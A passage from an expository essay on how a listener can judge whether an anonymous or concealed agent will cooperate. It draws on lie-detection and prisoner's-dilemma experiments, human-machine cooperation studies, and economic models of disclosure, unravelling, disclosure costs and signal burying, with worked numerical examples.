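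High stakes can also make honest people look worse. Judges watching silent video believed 54% of speakers who had little reason to care whether they were believed, but only 47% of those who had a strong reason. Someone who badly needs a deal may therefore look dishonest because she worries that others won't believe her. Clumsy writing may do similar harm. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence, with a correlation of 0.59 across many samples. If this carries over to written offers, a fluent exploiter has an advantage over a cooperative agent who writes badly.

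These averages do not show how well a listener can judge a stranger's promise, because in more than half of the samples the speakers had little or no incentive to be believed. Many of the lies were also small social ones, unlike a promise to cooperate for money. People may be better at judging what a partner will do than at judging whether a statement is true.

### Frank's theory of emotional signals

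In 1988 the economist Robert Frank suggested why people might be able to judge a stranger's promise well. On his theory, emotions such as guilt stop people from cheating even when they would benefit from it, and also show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to control. If guilt-prone people can recognise each other by these signs, they can cooperate where purely selfish people cannot, so their honesty benefits them in the long run.

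Mimicry makes promises harder to judge, because an exploiter who could blush and sound sincere at will would gain trust without being honest. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race, in which better reading of intentions favours better faking, and better faking favours better reading. The two abilities may reach a standoff, or one may outpace the other.

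Frank's answer depends on the effort of checking a partner, which people are more willing to make when they stand to lose more from cheats. With the payoffs of the running example, joining every agent is worth 2 on average when 80% of them are cooperative. A perfect check would raise this to 8, so the check is worth 6 to the listener. If 96% were cooperative, joining everyone would be worth 8.4 and a perfect check would raise this to 9.6, so the check would be worth only 1.2. As exploiters become rare, listeners stop checking, and exploiting becomes worthwhile again. The theory therefore predicts a lasting mixture of honest people and mimics, and signs of sincerity that are useful but never fully reliable.

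In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can read such signs. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) describe and repeat the experiment in *We can see inside*. Students who had not met before talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted their choices. Anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative during the conversation, but the predictions were still better than chance.

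Sparks and colleagues ran three similar experiments and found some ability to predict cooperation in the second and third, but not the first. They combined their results with those of Frank's group and two other teams. In the combined data, the odds that a student predicted cooperation were 2.2 times as high when the partner actually cooperated as when the partner defected. The true figure could plausibly be between 1.3 and 3.6, and the results of the six experiments differed by more than chance would explain. Bond and DePaulo's corresponding figure for telling truths from lies is 1.46. People may therefore be somewhat better at predicting whether a partner will cooperate than at catching liars, but the evidence does not firmly establish this.

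An ability of this size would be slightly useful to the listener. Suppose she could talk to the agent in person, and that people like her expect cooperation from 80% of the partners who do cooperate. An odds ratio of 2.2 then implies that they also expect it from about 65% of those who don't. A good impression raises her odds that the agent will cooperate from 4 to 1 to about 5 to 1. A bad one lowers them to about 2.3 to 1, which is below her threshold, so she should decline. If she follows her impressions, her average gain per offer rises from 2 to about 2.5.

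In all six experiments, people talked face to face for at least ten minutes, so they could see expressions, hear tone of voice and get answers to their questions. Sparks and colleagues note that predictions seem to be less accurate when people do not meet in person or do not know that a game is coming. If an agent communicates only in text, people cannot see a face or hear a voice, where Frank expected emotion to show. The agent can also delete a revealing sentence before anyone reads it, which a person cannot do with a blush. The experiments do not show how much of people's predictive ability would remain in writing, but there is little reason to expect that all of it would.

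### What the wording gives away

Even in text, how directly a speaker makes a promise gives some evidence of intent. The best place to study this has been the British television show *Golden Balls*, which ended each episode with a game in which two contestants chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Before choosing, they could talk face to face and usually tried to persuade each other that they would split. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) reports average stakes of more than $20,000, far higher than in student laboratory experiments.

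A contestant who plans to steal wants the other to split, so standard theory gives no weight to anything either of them says. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) asked whether the exact words mattered anyway. They proposed that people who dislike lying but intend to steal choose statements they can later defend as true. They classified each statement as explicit or implicit and as conditional or unconditional.

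Turmunkh and colleagues found that contestants who used conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional, so a contestant who says it and then steals has plainly lied. "I will split if you do" is conditional, so a speaker who steals can claim to have expected a theft. "I'm not the sort of person who steals" is implicit, because it does not strictly say what the speaker will do today.

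The contestants could see and hear each other, and they chose under their own identities in front of a television audience. A concealed agent has no such audience. But a listener can read the agent's wording as easily as a contestant can hear another's, so wording is one of the few cues in the research that remain when an agent is fully concealed.

The finding is probably more useful as a warning than as reassurance. Suppose she asks the agent whether it will do its part, and 90% of cooperative agents and 80% of exploiters answer with a plain yes. A plain yes then raises her odds that the agent is cooperative only from 4:1 to 4.5:1. An evasive answer, which comes from 10% of cooperative agents and 20% of exploiters, halves her odds to 2:1, and she should decline. But exploiters who know about the finding can avoid the penalty by giving a plain yes, and those who don't mind lying would give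 one anyway.

Evasive wording can also have innocent causes. A lawyer may add conditions to every commitment out of habit, and someone writing in a second language may be indirect without meaning to be. If cooperative agents of a certain kind hedge as often as exploiters do, a listener can't infer their intentions from their hedging. She needs to know what kind of agent she is dealing with before she can judge how it phrases a promise, but the agent may be hiding this.

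### When the partner may be a machine

In all these studies, people knew they were dealing with another person. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a program. The experimenters told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others, so they could separate the effect of the partner's conduct from the effect of what participants believed the partner was.

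The program was better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, but only while people thought it was human. When they knew it was a program, the advantage disappeared, and they stayed biased against it even after it had cooperated for many rounds. Participants could not see or hear their partner, so they could judge it only by its moves and a label that might be false. If an agent fully concealed what it was, people would have only its moves to judge by, and someone who dealt with it only once would have to decide whether to trust it before seeing them.

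People may cooperate less with machines for reasons other than distrust. Karpus and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that people expected artificial partners to be as cooperative as human ones but were more willing to exploit them. Participants seem to have felt less obliged to return a machine's good behaviour. A low rate of cooperation with machines is therefore poor evidence that people expect machines to cheat.

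Both experiments predate chatbots that can hold long, fluent conversations, so they are a poor guide to how people treat such systems today. They also concern how people respond to machines, and neither they nor the studies of human promises show how reliable a machine's own promise is. In Santa Barbara, a promise was good evidence because most people who kept the money were unwilling to promise first. A program has no such reluctance unless its designers or training gave it some, and a person who dislikes lying may find it easier to let a program write the message.

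A listener who can't tell whether she faces a person or a program has to average over both. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and that 80% of each are cooperative. Suppose also that every program promises, while people promise at the Santa Barbara rates, 73% for those who will cooperate and 26% for those who won't. Then about 87% of cooperative agents and 63% of exploiters promise, and the ratio of these rates is about 1.4, down from 2.9 for people alone. A promise raises her odds that the agent is cooperative from 4:1 to about 5.5:1. If she knew the agent was a person, it would raise them to more than 11:1.

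## Does withholding identity or evidence mean the worst?

Economists use the term "verifiable evidence" for anything an agent can show or withhold but cannot forge, such as a certificate. A promise doesn't qualify, because an exploiter can copy it. An agent with good evidence about itself would seem to have every reason to show it, so a listener may wonder why a concealed agent shows none. In 1981, economists worked out when the listener should assume the worst.

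### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be any of five types, numbered from 1 (the worst) to 5 (the best). Whatever its type, the agent has a certificate with its number on it, which it can show or keep silent about. The higher the listener thinks the number is, the better she treats the agent.

If the listener assumes that a silent agent is the average type, 3, then types 4 and 5 gain by showing their certificates. That leaves types 1, 2 and 3 silent, with an average of 2, so type 3 gains by showing its certificate too. The average then drops to 1.5, and type 2 does the same. Only type 1 has nothing to gain, so a listener who has followed the reasoning concludes that a silent agent is type 1. Economists call this unravelling.

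Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to show why a buyer should assume the worst when a seller withholds information. The buyer can tell from the box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and can be vague about it, but cannot lie. If the label says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have gained by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, which is when a seller has the most to gain by misleading people, and found that the seller still does best by disclosing everything.

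Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes whatever he left out is no better than the worst item he reported. A listener could apply this rule to a concealed agent that offers three references. If she knows it has had more clients, she should assume the others were no happier than the least happy of the three.

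### When the listener can only join or decline

In the joint project example, unravelling may never start. A cooperative agent earns 8 if the listener joins, no matter how sure she is that it is cooperative. Suppose every cooperative agent could prove that it was cooperative without losing anything. If 80% of agents are cooperative, the listener joins even when an agent shows no proof, so a cooperative agent gains nothing by showing it. If no agent shows proof, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. If only 70% were cooperative, she would decline silent agents, so every cooperative agent would show its proof and only exploiters would stay silent.

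Even at 80%, the outcome could easily change. Some cooperative agents may show their proof anyway, out of habit or pride, and each one that does lowers the share of cooperative agents in the silent group. Once more than a quarter of the cooperative agents show proof, the silent group has fewer than three of them for every exploiter, which is below the listener's threshold. She should then decline silent agents, so the remaining cooperative agents have to show their proof too. She would then average 8 per offer instead of 2.

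An agent's failure to show evidence is a reason to worry if honest agents in that setting routinely show it, but it reveals little if hardly any agents do.

### The premises

The unravelling argument assumes that nobody can forge the evidence, that the agent can show it without effort or risk, that the listener knows the agent has it, that every type of agent wants the listener to believe the same thing, and that the listener interprets silence correctly. Most of these assumptions are doubtful when an agent conceals its identity and origin.

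Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a law against false advertising might keep the salesman truthful, and in Grossman's model the seller can guarantee his statements. Laws and guarantees do little to bind an agent that nobody can find, so evidence from a concealed agent is useful only if the listener can check it before she joins. A photograph of a company pass is weak evidence because she can't tell whether it is genuine. She has stronger evidence if she calls the company on its published number and it confirms that the agent works there, because an exploiter would find that much harder to fake.

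Grossman's result also covers only disclosures that take almost no effort or expense to make or check. A doctor can easily tell a patient which medical school he attended and how many malpractice suits he faces, but to explain his research on ulcers, he might first have to teach the patient four years of medicine. For a concealed agent, the greater obstacle may be the harm that could follow from revealing its name. An agent with such a reason to hide may stay silent whatever its intentions.

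Milgrom's buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can tell when the salesman is hiding something. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive, and shows that a seller with a bad result can then keep quiet and pass for one with no clear result. How safely a listener can assume that a concealed agent is hiding something depends on what is missing. Almost every person or company has a name and could state it, so the listener knows that an agent that gives none is withholding it. But many honest agents have no proof of good intentions to show. A newly founded firm, for example, has no record of past dealings.

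The premise that all types want the listener to hold the same belief is true in the example, since every agent wants her to join. It can fail when she has more than two possible responses.

### Which identity would be the bad one?

Identities do not lie on a single scale from worst to best, as the numbers 1 to 5 do. Suppose an unnamed agent offers to exchange data with a drug company. The agent could represent a university, a rival company or a government office, or it could be a program that a hobbyist runs. The drug company would probably worry most about the rival, while a human rights group that received the same offer might worry most about the government office. Unless the listener knows which identity would make her decline, she cannot tell what a silent agent would be trying to hide.

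The listener also has to know how bad the worst identity is. In the trade association example, 95% of members and 65% of outsiders are cooperative. If every member shows a membership card that nobody can forge, an agent that shows no card must be an outsider. The listener should decline, because joining outsiders would lose her 4 on average. Although the agent has the worst identity, she would be wrong to conclude that it is probably an exploiter, since almost two in three outsiders are cooperative. If 78% of outsiders were cooperative, she could assume the worst about the agent's identity and still join.

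*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) sets out what a decision-maker must know for this kind of scepticism to work. If she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the speaker's aims, she may be able to get all the relevant information from a single interested party. Otherwise, adding more speakers who compete to influence her does not generally solve the problem. It can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because a speaker's opponent gains by revealing what the speaker left out. Opposition is less likely to help a listener dealing with a concealed agent, because the agent's opponents may not know that it is making the offer.

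*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) extends the theory to types that differ in more than one respect, as identities do. In the paper, sceptical listeners attribute any message that reveals less than everything to a "worst case type", a type that no other possible sender of that message would want to be mistaken for. In the game with five numbers, the worst case type for a silent agent is 1.

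Sometimes no assumption about a silent party will get every kind of party to identify itself. Suppose an unnamed buyer offers to buy a piece of land and could be either a property company or a charity. The landowner would ask a company for a high price. She would ask a charity for less, but only after spending months checking what it planned to do with the land. The company would like to be taken for a charity so that it pays less, while a charity in a hurry would like to be taken for a company to avoid the wait. So the company stays silent if she assumes that a silent buyer is a charity, and the charity stays silent if she assumes that a silent buyer is a company.

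Hagenbach and colleagues also find that, in one class of games, full disclosure is possible only if a good type can show evidence that sets it apart from the types that would like to imitate it. If honest and fraudulent companies can both register, for example, a registration certificate does not distinguish them, and an honest company gains little by showing one. A company's failure to show one is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

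### What people infer from silence

Even when all the other premises hold, listeners may not draw the inference. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game that closely follows the theory. According to the working paper, the main sessions at Harvard Business School involved 324 people and 7,290 pairings. In each of 45 rounds, the computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5 for each pair, with all five equally likely. The sender saw the number and either reported it or said nothing. The receiver, who knew the sender could not lie, then guessed the number to the nearest half. She earned more the closer her guess was, and the sender earned more the higher she guessed.

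Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and about 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. Unravelling therefore occurred among the higher numbers much as the theory predicts, but stalled at the lower ones. The table compares receivers' guesses when the sender stayed silent with the true average of the withheld numbers. "Feedback" means that players learned the secret number after every round.

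| Condition | Average guess after silence | True average of withheld numbers | Guess in last 15 rounds | True average in last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, same role throughout | 2.24 | 1.73 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| No feedback, random role each round | 2.28 | 1.80 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| Feedback, random role each round | 1.90 | 1.68 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high and were still guessing too high in the last 15 rounds. With feedback, they had almost stopped by then.

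Receivers were too trusting, but the theory's answer of always guessing 1 would also have been wrong. Across all three conditions, silent senders had a 1 only 51% of the time, a 2 in 32% of cases, and a 3 or higher in the rest. That guess would have been 0.7 to 0.8 too low on average, further from the truth than most receivers' guesses were. The best guess about a silent sender depends on what senders actually do, and many of them did not disclose when, according to the theory, they should have.

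Receivers erred partly because they underestimated how often others disclose middling numbers. In the sessions without feedback, they thought senders reported a 2 about 27% of the time, but the true figure was about 42%. They therefore overestimated how many silent senders had a 2 or 3. The mistake was hard to correct. When Jin and colleagues raised the stakes tenfold, receivers lost about the same share of what they could have earned. Their guesses also didn't improve significantly when they saw totals for how often senders in their session had reported each number. In two of the three conditions, people made the mistake even after playing the sender themselves.

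Without feedback, senders expected receivers to guess between 2.1 and 2.3 after a silence, which was close to what receivers actually guessed. A sender with a 1 therefore gained a lot by hiding it, since receivers guessed between 1.2 and 1.6 when he reported it. Hiding a 2 made almost no difference. With feedback, receivers guessed 1.9 on average after a silence and 2.2 after a reported 2, and senders reported half of their 2s.

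### Meeting a concealed agent only once

A listener who meets an agent only once is like a receiver who gets no feedback, but without even the 45 rounds of practice. The closest comparison is the first 15 rounds, when receivers guessed between 2.2 and 2.5 after a silence, while the true averages were between 1.8 and 1.9. Such a listener will probably think too well of an agent that withholds evidence it could easily show. The experiment suggests that hiding is most likely to benefit a seller in a single meeting, because the buyer has had no chance to learn, whereas Grossman's reasoning implies that the seller cannot profit from hiding even then.

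Ordinary life may not give her much practice either. She never finds out whether she was right to decline a silent agent, and if she joins one and things go well, she may not learn who it was. Jin and colleagues point to similar behaviour outside the laboratory, where film companies tend not to show critics their weaker films before release and audiences do not fully allow for this when choosing what to see.

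The experiment also roughly shows how much silence could matter in the example. Suppose that only type 1 is an exploiter, so that 80% of agents are cooperative as before, and that agents withhold evidence as often as these senders did. About 22% of cooperative agents and 89% of exploiters would stay silent. The likelihood ratio is about 0.24, which lowers the listener's odds from 4 to 1 to about even. This is far below her threshold of 3 to 1, so she should decline.

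This calculation is probably too harsh on a real concealed agent. Receivers in the laboratory knew that the sender had a number and could report it for free. A listener without that assurance should expect a larger share of cooperative agents to stay silent. If 89% of exploiters stay silent, she should decline a silent agent only when fewer than about 67% of cooperative agents do the same. Her decision therefore depends on how often cooperative agents stay silent, which she may know very little about.

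### When checking gets cheaper

A listener who learns nothing from the agent can look for evidence herself. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, show that making such checks cheaper can leave her worse informed. In their model, a sender wants an audience to accept a proposal that may be good or bad. Before knowing which it is, the sender chooses a public test, and a more revealing test costs more. After seeing the result, each listener decides whether to pay for a check that reveals the truth, at a price that varies by listener.

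Suppose the proposal has a 25% chance of being good, and listeners accept it if they think the chance is at least 50%. The table gives the results for one set of costs that fits the model. The average cost of a check is a quarter lower in the second column than in the first.

| | Dearer checks | Cheaper checks |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender does | Runs a public test | Runs no test |
| Listeners who check for themselves | 37.5% | 50% |
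| Listeners who learn the truth for certain | 87.5% | 50% |

When checking is harder, the sender's best test exposes the proposal as bad half of the time. The rest of the time, the proposal has an even chance of being good, and three in four listeners check it. When checking becomes easier, the sender drops the test. Half of the listeners then check, and the other half learn nothing for certain.

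The sender drops the test because cheap checks make it less useful. A check can only turn listeners against a proposal that has a favourable test result, since they would otherwise accept it, and can only win them over to an untested one, since they would otherwise reject it. As checks become more common, the sender gains less by paying for a test and more by letting listeners find the good proposals themselves.

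The extra checks do not make up for the lost test. At a 25% chance, listeners are already fairly sure that the proposal is bad, and many don't think it's worth paying to find out. They make more mistakes than before and are worse off on average, even though they spend less on checking. With these costs, the sender is worse off too.

With other costs, cheaper checks lead the sender to disclose more, so the model does not show that cheaper checks are generally harmful. Its sender also chooses the test before knowing the truth, so listeners can't infer anything about the proposal from the absence of a test. The model therefore fits an online marketplace deciding how carefully to vet its anonymous sellers better than it fits a single agent that already knows who it is. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds a similar effect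 among senders who already hold evidence. When disclosure is costly, better outside information can discourage it, and the listener may be worse off.

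## What good reasons can a cooperative agent have for staying hidden?

Knowing why cooperative agents conceal themselves helps a listener estimate how many do. Disclosure may harm them, or they may have nothing to disclose. Sometimes honest and dishonest agents prefer silence for the same reason, and in a few settings hiding even counts in an agent's favour.

### When disclosure is costly

An employee who reports wrongdoing under her own name may lose her job, and plans that a company shows a partner may reach a competitor. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modelled such harm as a fixed cost that a party incurs whenever it discloses. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) puts his model into a form that is easy to solve.

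Suppose a seller's goods are worth x, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller knows x and can prove it at a cost of c. Buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth, and they pay P to a seller who proves nothing. A seller who proves x nets x − c, so the seller stays silent if x is below P + c. The goods of silent sellers are then worth (P + c)/2 on average. Buyers pay this average, so P = (P + c)/2, which gives P = c. Sellers with goods worth less than 2c therefore stay silent, and buyers pay them c.

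If proof costs 0.1, sellers whose goods are worth less than 0.2 stay silent, and buyers pay them 0.1. A seller with goods worth 0.15 would keep only 0.05 after paying for proof. If proof costs 0.5 or more, nobody proves anything and every seller gets 0.5.

The cost of proof is a good reason for only some kinds of silence. When proof costs 0.1, a seller with goods worth 0.9 would get 0.8 by proving their value and 0.1 by staying silent, so buyers should not believe a seller who claims to have excellent goods but offers no proof. The claim becomes plausible only if proof is very expensive.

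Every seller may also disclose even when proof costs money. Suppose an appraiser charges 30% of the value he certifies. A seller whose good is worth x then discloses if 0.7x is at least P, the price of an uncertified good. The silent sellers' goods are therefore worth less than P/0.7, and P/1.4 on average. This average is always less than P, so buyers keep lowering their estimate until it reaches 0 and every seller has disclosed. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that full disclosure is possible whenever no type would be worse off proving its value than being taken for the worst type. Even with a fixed fee, disclosure can be complete if very bad types are common enough, because a seller then loses more by being grouped with them than by paying for proof.

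In the joint project, a cooperative agent gains 8 if the listener joins. If she declines silent agents, it will identify itself as long as the harm from doing so is less than 8. If the harm would be 50, perhaps because a former employer would sue, it will stay silent and forgo the project. The listener can therefore ask whether the harm an agent fears is large compared with what it would gain if she joined.

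### When there is nothing to show

Some honest agents, such as new firms, have no record to show. Ronald Dye modelled this case in 1985. In his model, disclosure is free, but some parties have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none.

Let q be the share of sellers without evidence. Sellers with evidence show it if x is at least P and otherwise pretend to have none. The sellers who show nothing are therefore a mixture of those without evidence, whose goods are worth 0.5 on average, like everyone's, and those hiding bad evidence, whose goods average P/2. P matches the average of this mixture only if it equals √q/(1 + √q).

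| Sellers without evidence | Value of silence | Sellers with evidence who hide it | Silent sellers who really have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 9% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 33% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 44% | 80% |

With q at 25%, for example, a quarter of all sellers have nothing to show. Another quarter have evidence that their goods are worth less than 1/3 and hide it. The two groups' goods are worth 1/2 and 1/6 on average, so the average for all silent sellers is 1/3.

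The top row of the table should worry a listener most. When only 1% of sellers lack evidence, 9% of the others can withhold theirs and pass as sellers who have none. A few honest newcomers are enough to keep buyers from assuming the worst about silent sellers, and most of the sellers who benefit are not newcomers.

### When the listener cannot tell which reason applies

A listener usually doesn't know how much an agent would lose by disclosing. Bertomeu and colleagues treat every obstacle to disclosure as a private cost c that may differ between parties. A party worth x stays silent if x is less than P + c, where P is the value the listener assigns to silent parties. P must equal the average worth of the parties who stay silent, so P = E[x | x < P + c]. If c is always 0, this becomes the unravelling argument. If c is the same for everyone, it becomes Verrecchia's model, and if c is 0 for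 some and infinite for the rest, it becomes Dye's.

Suppose that half of the sellers can prove what their goods are worth for free, the other half would have to pay 0.4, and buyers can't tell which half a seller belongs to. If every seller instead had to pay the average cost of 0.2, buyers would pay a silent seller 0.2, and 40% of sellers would stay silent. With the split costs, buyers pay a silent seller about 0.28, and 48% stay silent. Sellers who can prove their value for free stay silent whenever their goods are worth less than 0.28. Buyers pay them more than those goods are worth because the sellers with costly proof raise the average value of the goods sold in silence.

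The same costs can also support several interpretations of silence. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a fixed cost of 3 in which silence could be worth about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. Each value can be correct because buyers' expectations affect who stays silent. When buyers expect more from silent sellers, more of the better sellers stay silent, which makes the higher expectation correct. They argue that the highest value should prevail, because when buyers expect less, a silent seller can propose the higher value, and the sellers who gain by proposing it are exactly those who would make it correct. This argument assumes that buyers know the distribution of values and costs, which a listener facing a concealed agent rarely knows.

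Bertomeu and colleagues also tested the idea on companies' forecasts of their own earnings, using 19,060 annual observations. If all companies faced the same fixed cost of disclosure, or if some had no evidence to disclose, as in Dye's model, no company should publish news below a certain cutoff. Many companies did publish bad news, so the researchers estimated how much the cost of disclosure varies. In units of the standard deviation of actual earnings, the average cost was 1.8 and its standard deviation was 4.0. If costs follow a normal curve, as the method assumes, about a third of companies would gain from disclosing for its own sake. The estimates also imply that investors should lower their expectations by only 0.11 units when a company stays silent.

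Silence was therefore fairly weak evidence of bad news among these companies, but they were publicly named and investors knew much else about them. The estimates also assume that a company's disclosure cost is unrelated to its news. When Bertomeu and colleagues dropped that assumption, they could no longer determine from the data how large the costs were. A listener has the same difficulty with a concealed agent, because the facts most harmful to reveal may also be the ones she most wants to know.

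### When every type prefers silence

In these models, the best types would like to stand out if they could do so easily. In other cases, no type wants to stand out. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which Rayco needs one of two tasks done and only Sally knows which one is efficient. Rayco can hire her for Job 1, hire her for Job 2, or make her a well-paid manager who chooses the task herself.

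| | Hired for Job 1 | Hired for Job 2 | Hired as manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 is efficient | Sally 2, Rayco 5 | Sally 1, Rayco −2 | Sally 3, Rayco 3 |
| Task 2 is efficient | Sally 1, Rayco −2 | Sally 2, Rayco 5 | Sally 3, Rayco 3 |

If Sally reveals the efficient task, Rayco hires her for that job and she gets 2. If she keeps quiet and Rayco thinks the tasks equally likely, hiring her for either job is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average and hiring her as a manager is worth 3, so Rayco makes her the manager and she gets 3. She prefers silence whichever task is efficient, so Rayco learns nothing about the task from her silence. Rayco would have to be more than 5/7 sure of the task before it offered her a specific job.

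In theory there is also an equilibrium in which Sally reveals everything. It holds only if Rayco takes every possible remark, including "I won't tell you", as a hint that one particular task is efficient. Farrell and Rabin find this ludicrous between people who share a language. Sally can point out that she would refuse to answer regardless of what she knew, and Rayco has no reason to doubt her.

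Rayco would do better if it could commit in advance to giving Sally Job 1 unless she asked for Job 2. If Sally knew that Task 2 was efficient, she would then ask for Job 2, because her payoff would be 2 instead of 1. But in a single meeting the threat isn't credible, because once Sally has refused to answer, Rayco prefers to make her the manager. A marketplace with a fixed rule against unnamed sellers has made this kind of commitment, so it is in a stronger position than one listener deciding about one offer.

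A broker who withholds a client's name for fear that the other side will go straight to the client is in much the same position as Sally. If honest and dishonest brokers withhold the name equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener's odds stay at 4 to 1. That fear is a good reason to hide the client's name, but it would not explain why the broker also hid his own.

### When hiding makes a good impression

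American donors made 17 anonymous gifts of more than $10 million each in 2017, and people tend to admire such donors more than those who put their names on buildings. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) explain this with the signal-burying game. A sender of high, medium or low quality wants a receiver to accept him as a partner. High and medium senders can pay for a signal, such as a large donation, that low senders can't afford. A sender who pays can show the signal openly or bury it, in which case the receiver discovers it only with probability r. If she discovers it, she also learns that he tried to hide it.

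Selective receivers want only high senders, while other receivers accept medium senders too. In the equilibrium Hoffman and colleagues focus on, high senders bury their signals, medium senders signal openly, and low senders don't signal. Selective receivers accept only senders whose buried signal they discover, while the others accept anyone whose signal they see.

Let q be the share of selective receivers, r the chance that a buried signal is discovered, and S and W what a sender gains from a selective and a less selective partner. An open signal earns (1 − q)W, and a buried one earns r(qS + (1 − q)W). For the equilibrium to hold, high senders must gain more by burying the signal than by sending it openly, medium senders must gain less, and both must gain at least as much as they give up to send it. In the simulations of Hoffman and colleagues, half of the receivers were selective, a buried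 signal was discovered one time in three, and sending a signal reduced the sender's payoff by 1.

| Sender | Gain from a selective partner | Gain from a less selective partner | Average earned by an open signal | Average earned by a buried signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

High senders can accept losing some of the less selective partners because they gain so much more from the selective ones. In other cases, they can risk hiding because their good deeds are more likely to be discovered anyway. Hoffman and colleagues point out that donations are seldom completely anonymous. A donor's friends often find out and conclude that the donor was generous without wanting public credit.

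Quillien (2019), in *Universal modesty in signal-burying games*, simplifies the payoffs and finds another equilibrium, in which medium senders bury their signals too. Burying no longer separates the two types, but a discovered signal can still be evidence of a high sender if high senders' signals are discovered more often. In one of his simulations, 30% of senders were high, 40% medium and 30% low, and buried signals were discovered 80% of the time for high senders and 40% for medium ones. If all high and medium senders buried their signals, high senders would make up 60% of the senders whose signals were discovered, but only 10% of those about whom receivers discovered nothing.

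That last figure is the relevant one for a listener who knows nothing about a concealed agent. To her, a buried signal that nobody has discovered looks the same as no signal. In Quillien's version of the original equilibrium, receivers turn away silent senders as long as low senders outnumber the high senders whose signals stayed hidden. The agent earns credit only when someone discovers its signal, and even then the listener needs to know that the agent did not arrange the discovery. If an accomplice pretends to mention an exploiter's secret donations by accident, the listener learns nothing unless she can confirm that someone paid the money.

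### Anonymous members of a known group

Anonymity can also make behaviour more informative about a group. *Secret Santa* (Hugh-Jones and Reinstein, 2009) opens with the example of co-workers who are thinking of going on strike and wonder whether they can rely on each other. Generosity in their past Christmas presents is better evidence of how people in that workplace behave if the presents were anonymous, because some people may have given generous named presents only to win favour.

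Anonymous gifts can show a group roughly how many of its members are cooperative, though not which ones, and they can do this with smaller gifts than public giving would require. Suppose a selfish member would lose 100 if his colleagues found out he was selfish and excluded him. He would make any public gift smaller than 100 to avoid exclusion, so a public gift has to be larger than that to be evidence of good character. An anonymous gift can't protect him from exclusion. It can only make the group look slightly more generous, which is worth very little to him in a large group, so he may not make even a small one. *Anonymous rituals* (Hugh-Jones and Reinstein, 2012) uses a model of this kind to explain why churches may publish the total of their donations but keep each person's gift secret.

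In an experiment testing the argument, students in groups of five played two rounds of contributing to a common fund. Three members contributed in the first round. The other two saw the amounts and could exclude one contributor before all the remaining members played the second round. In half of the groups, these two saw who had given each amount. In the other half, they saw only the amounts, so they could not deliberately exclude the member who gave least. Everyone did this 15 times, in newly mixed groups.

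When contributors were identifiable, those who gave nothing in the first round had a 78% chance of being excluded, compared with 4% for those who gave four units. Many gave generously at first and then very little once the threat of exclusion had passed, so their first contribution barely predicted their second. When contributors were anonymous, the first contribution predicted the second much better. Players also guessed each other's behaviour more accurately, with a correlation of 0.39 between guess and behaviour, compared with 0.26 in the identifiable groups. Average giving in the second round stayed above 30% of what players had in the anonymous groups, but fell to about 10% in the identifiable groups. The evidence for this last difference is moderate because it rests on few sessions (p = 0.07 when Hugh-Jones and Reinstein counted each session as a single observation).

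A listener can use results of this kind as a reference class. If a marketplace keeps its sellers' names secret but reports that 95% of them delivered, she can start from odds of 19 to 1 that a seller she meets there will deliver. She first has to know that the seller belongs to that group, and she still learns nothing about how it differs from the others.

### Hints for the like-minded

People also hide facts about themselves to avoid antagonising those who differ from them. *Evolution of Cooperation via Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) studies hints that people similar to the speaker understand and others miss, such as a joke that is funny only to those who share background knowledge. When a speaker signals openly, everyone learns where they stand, and dissimilar people may come to dislike them. Covert signals avoid this, but similar people sometimes miss them too.

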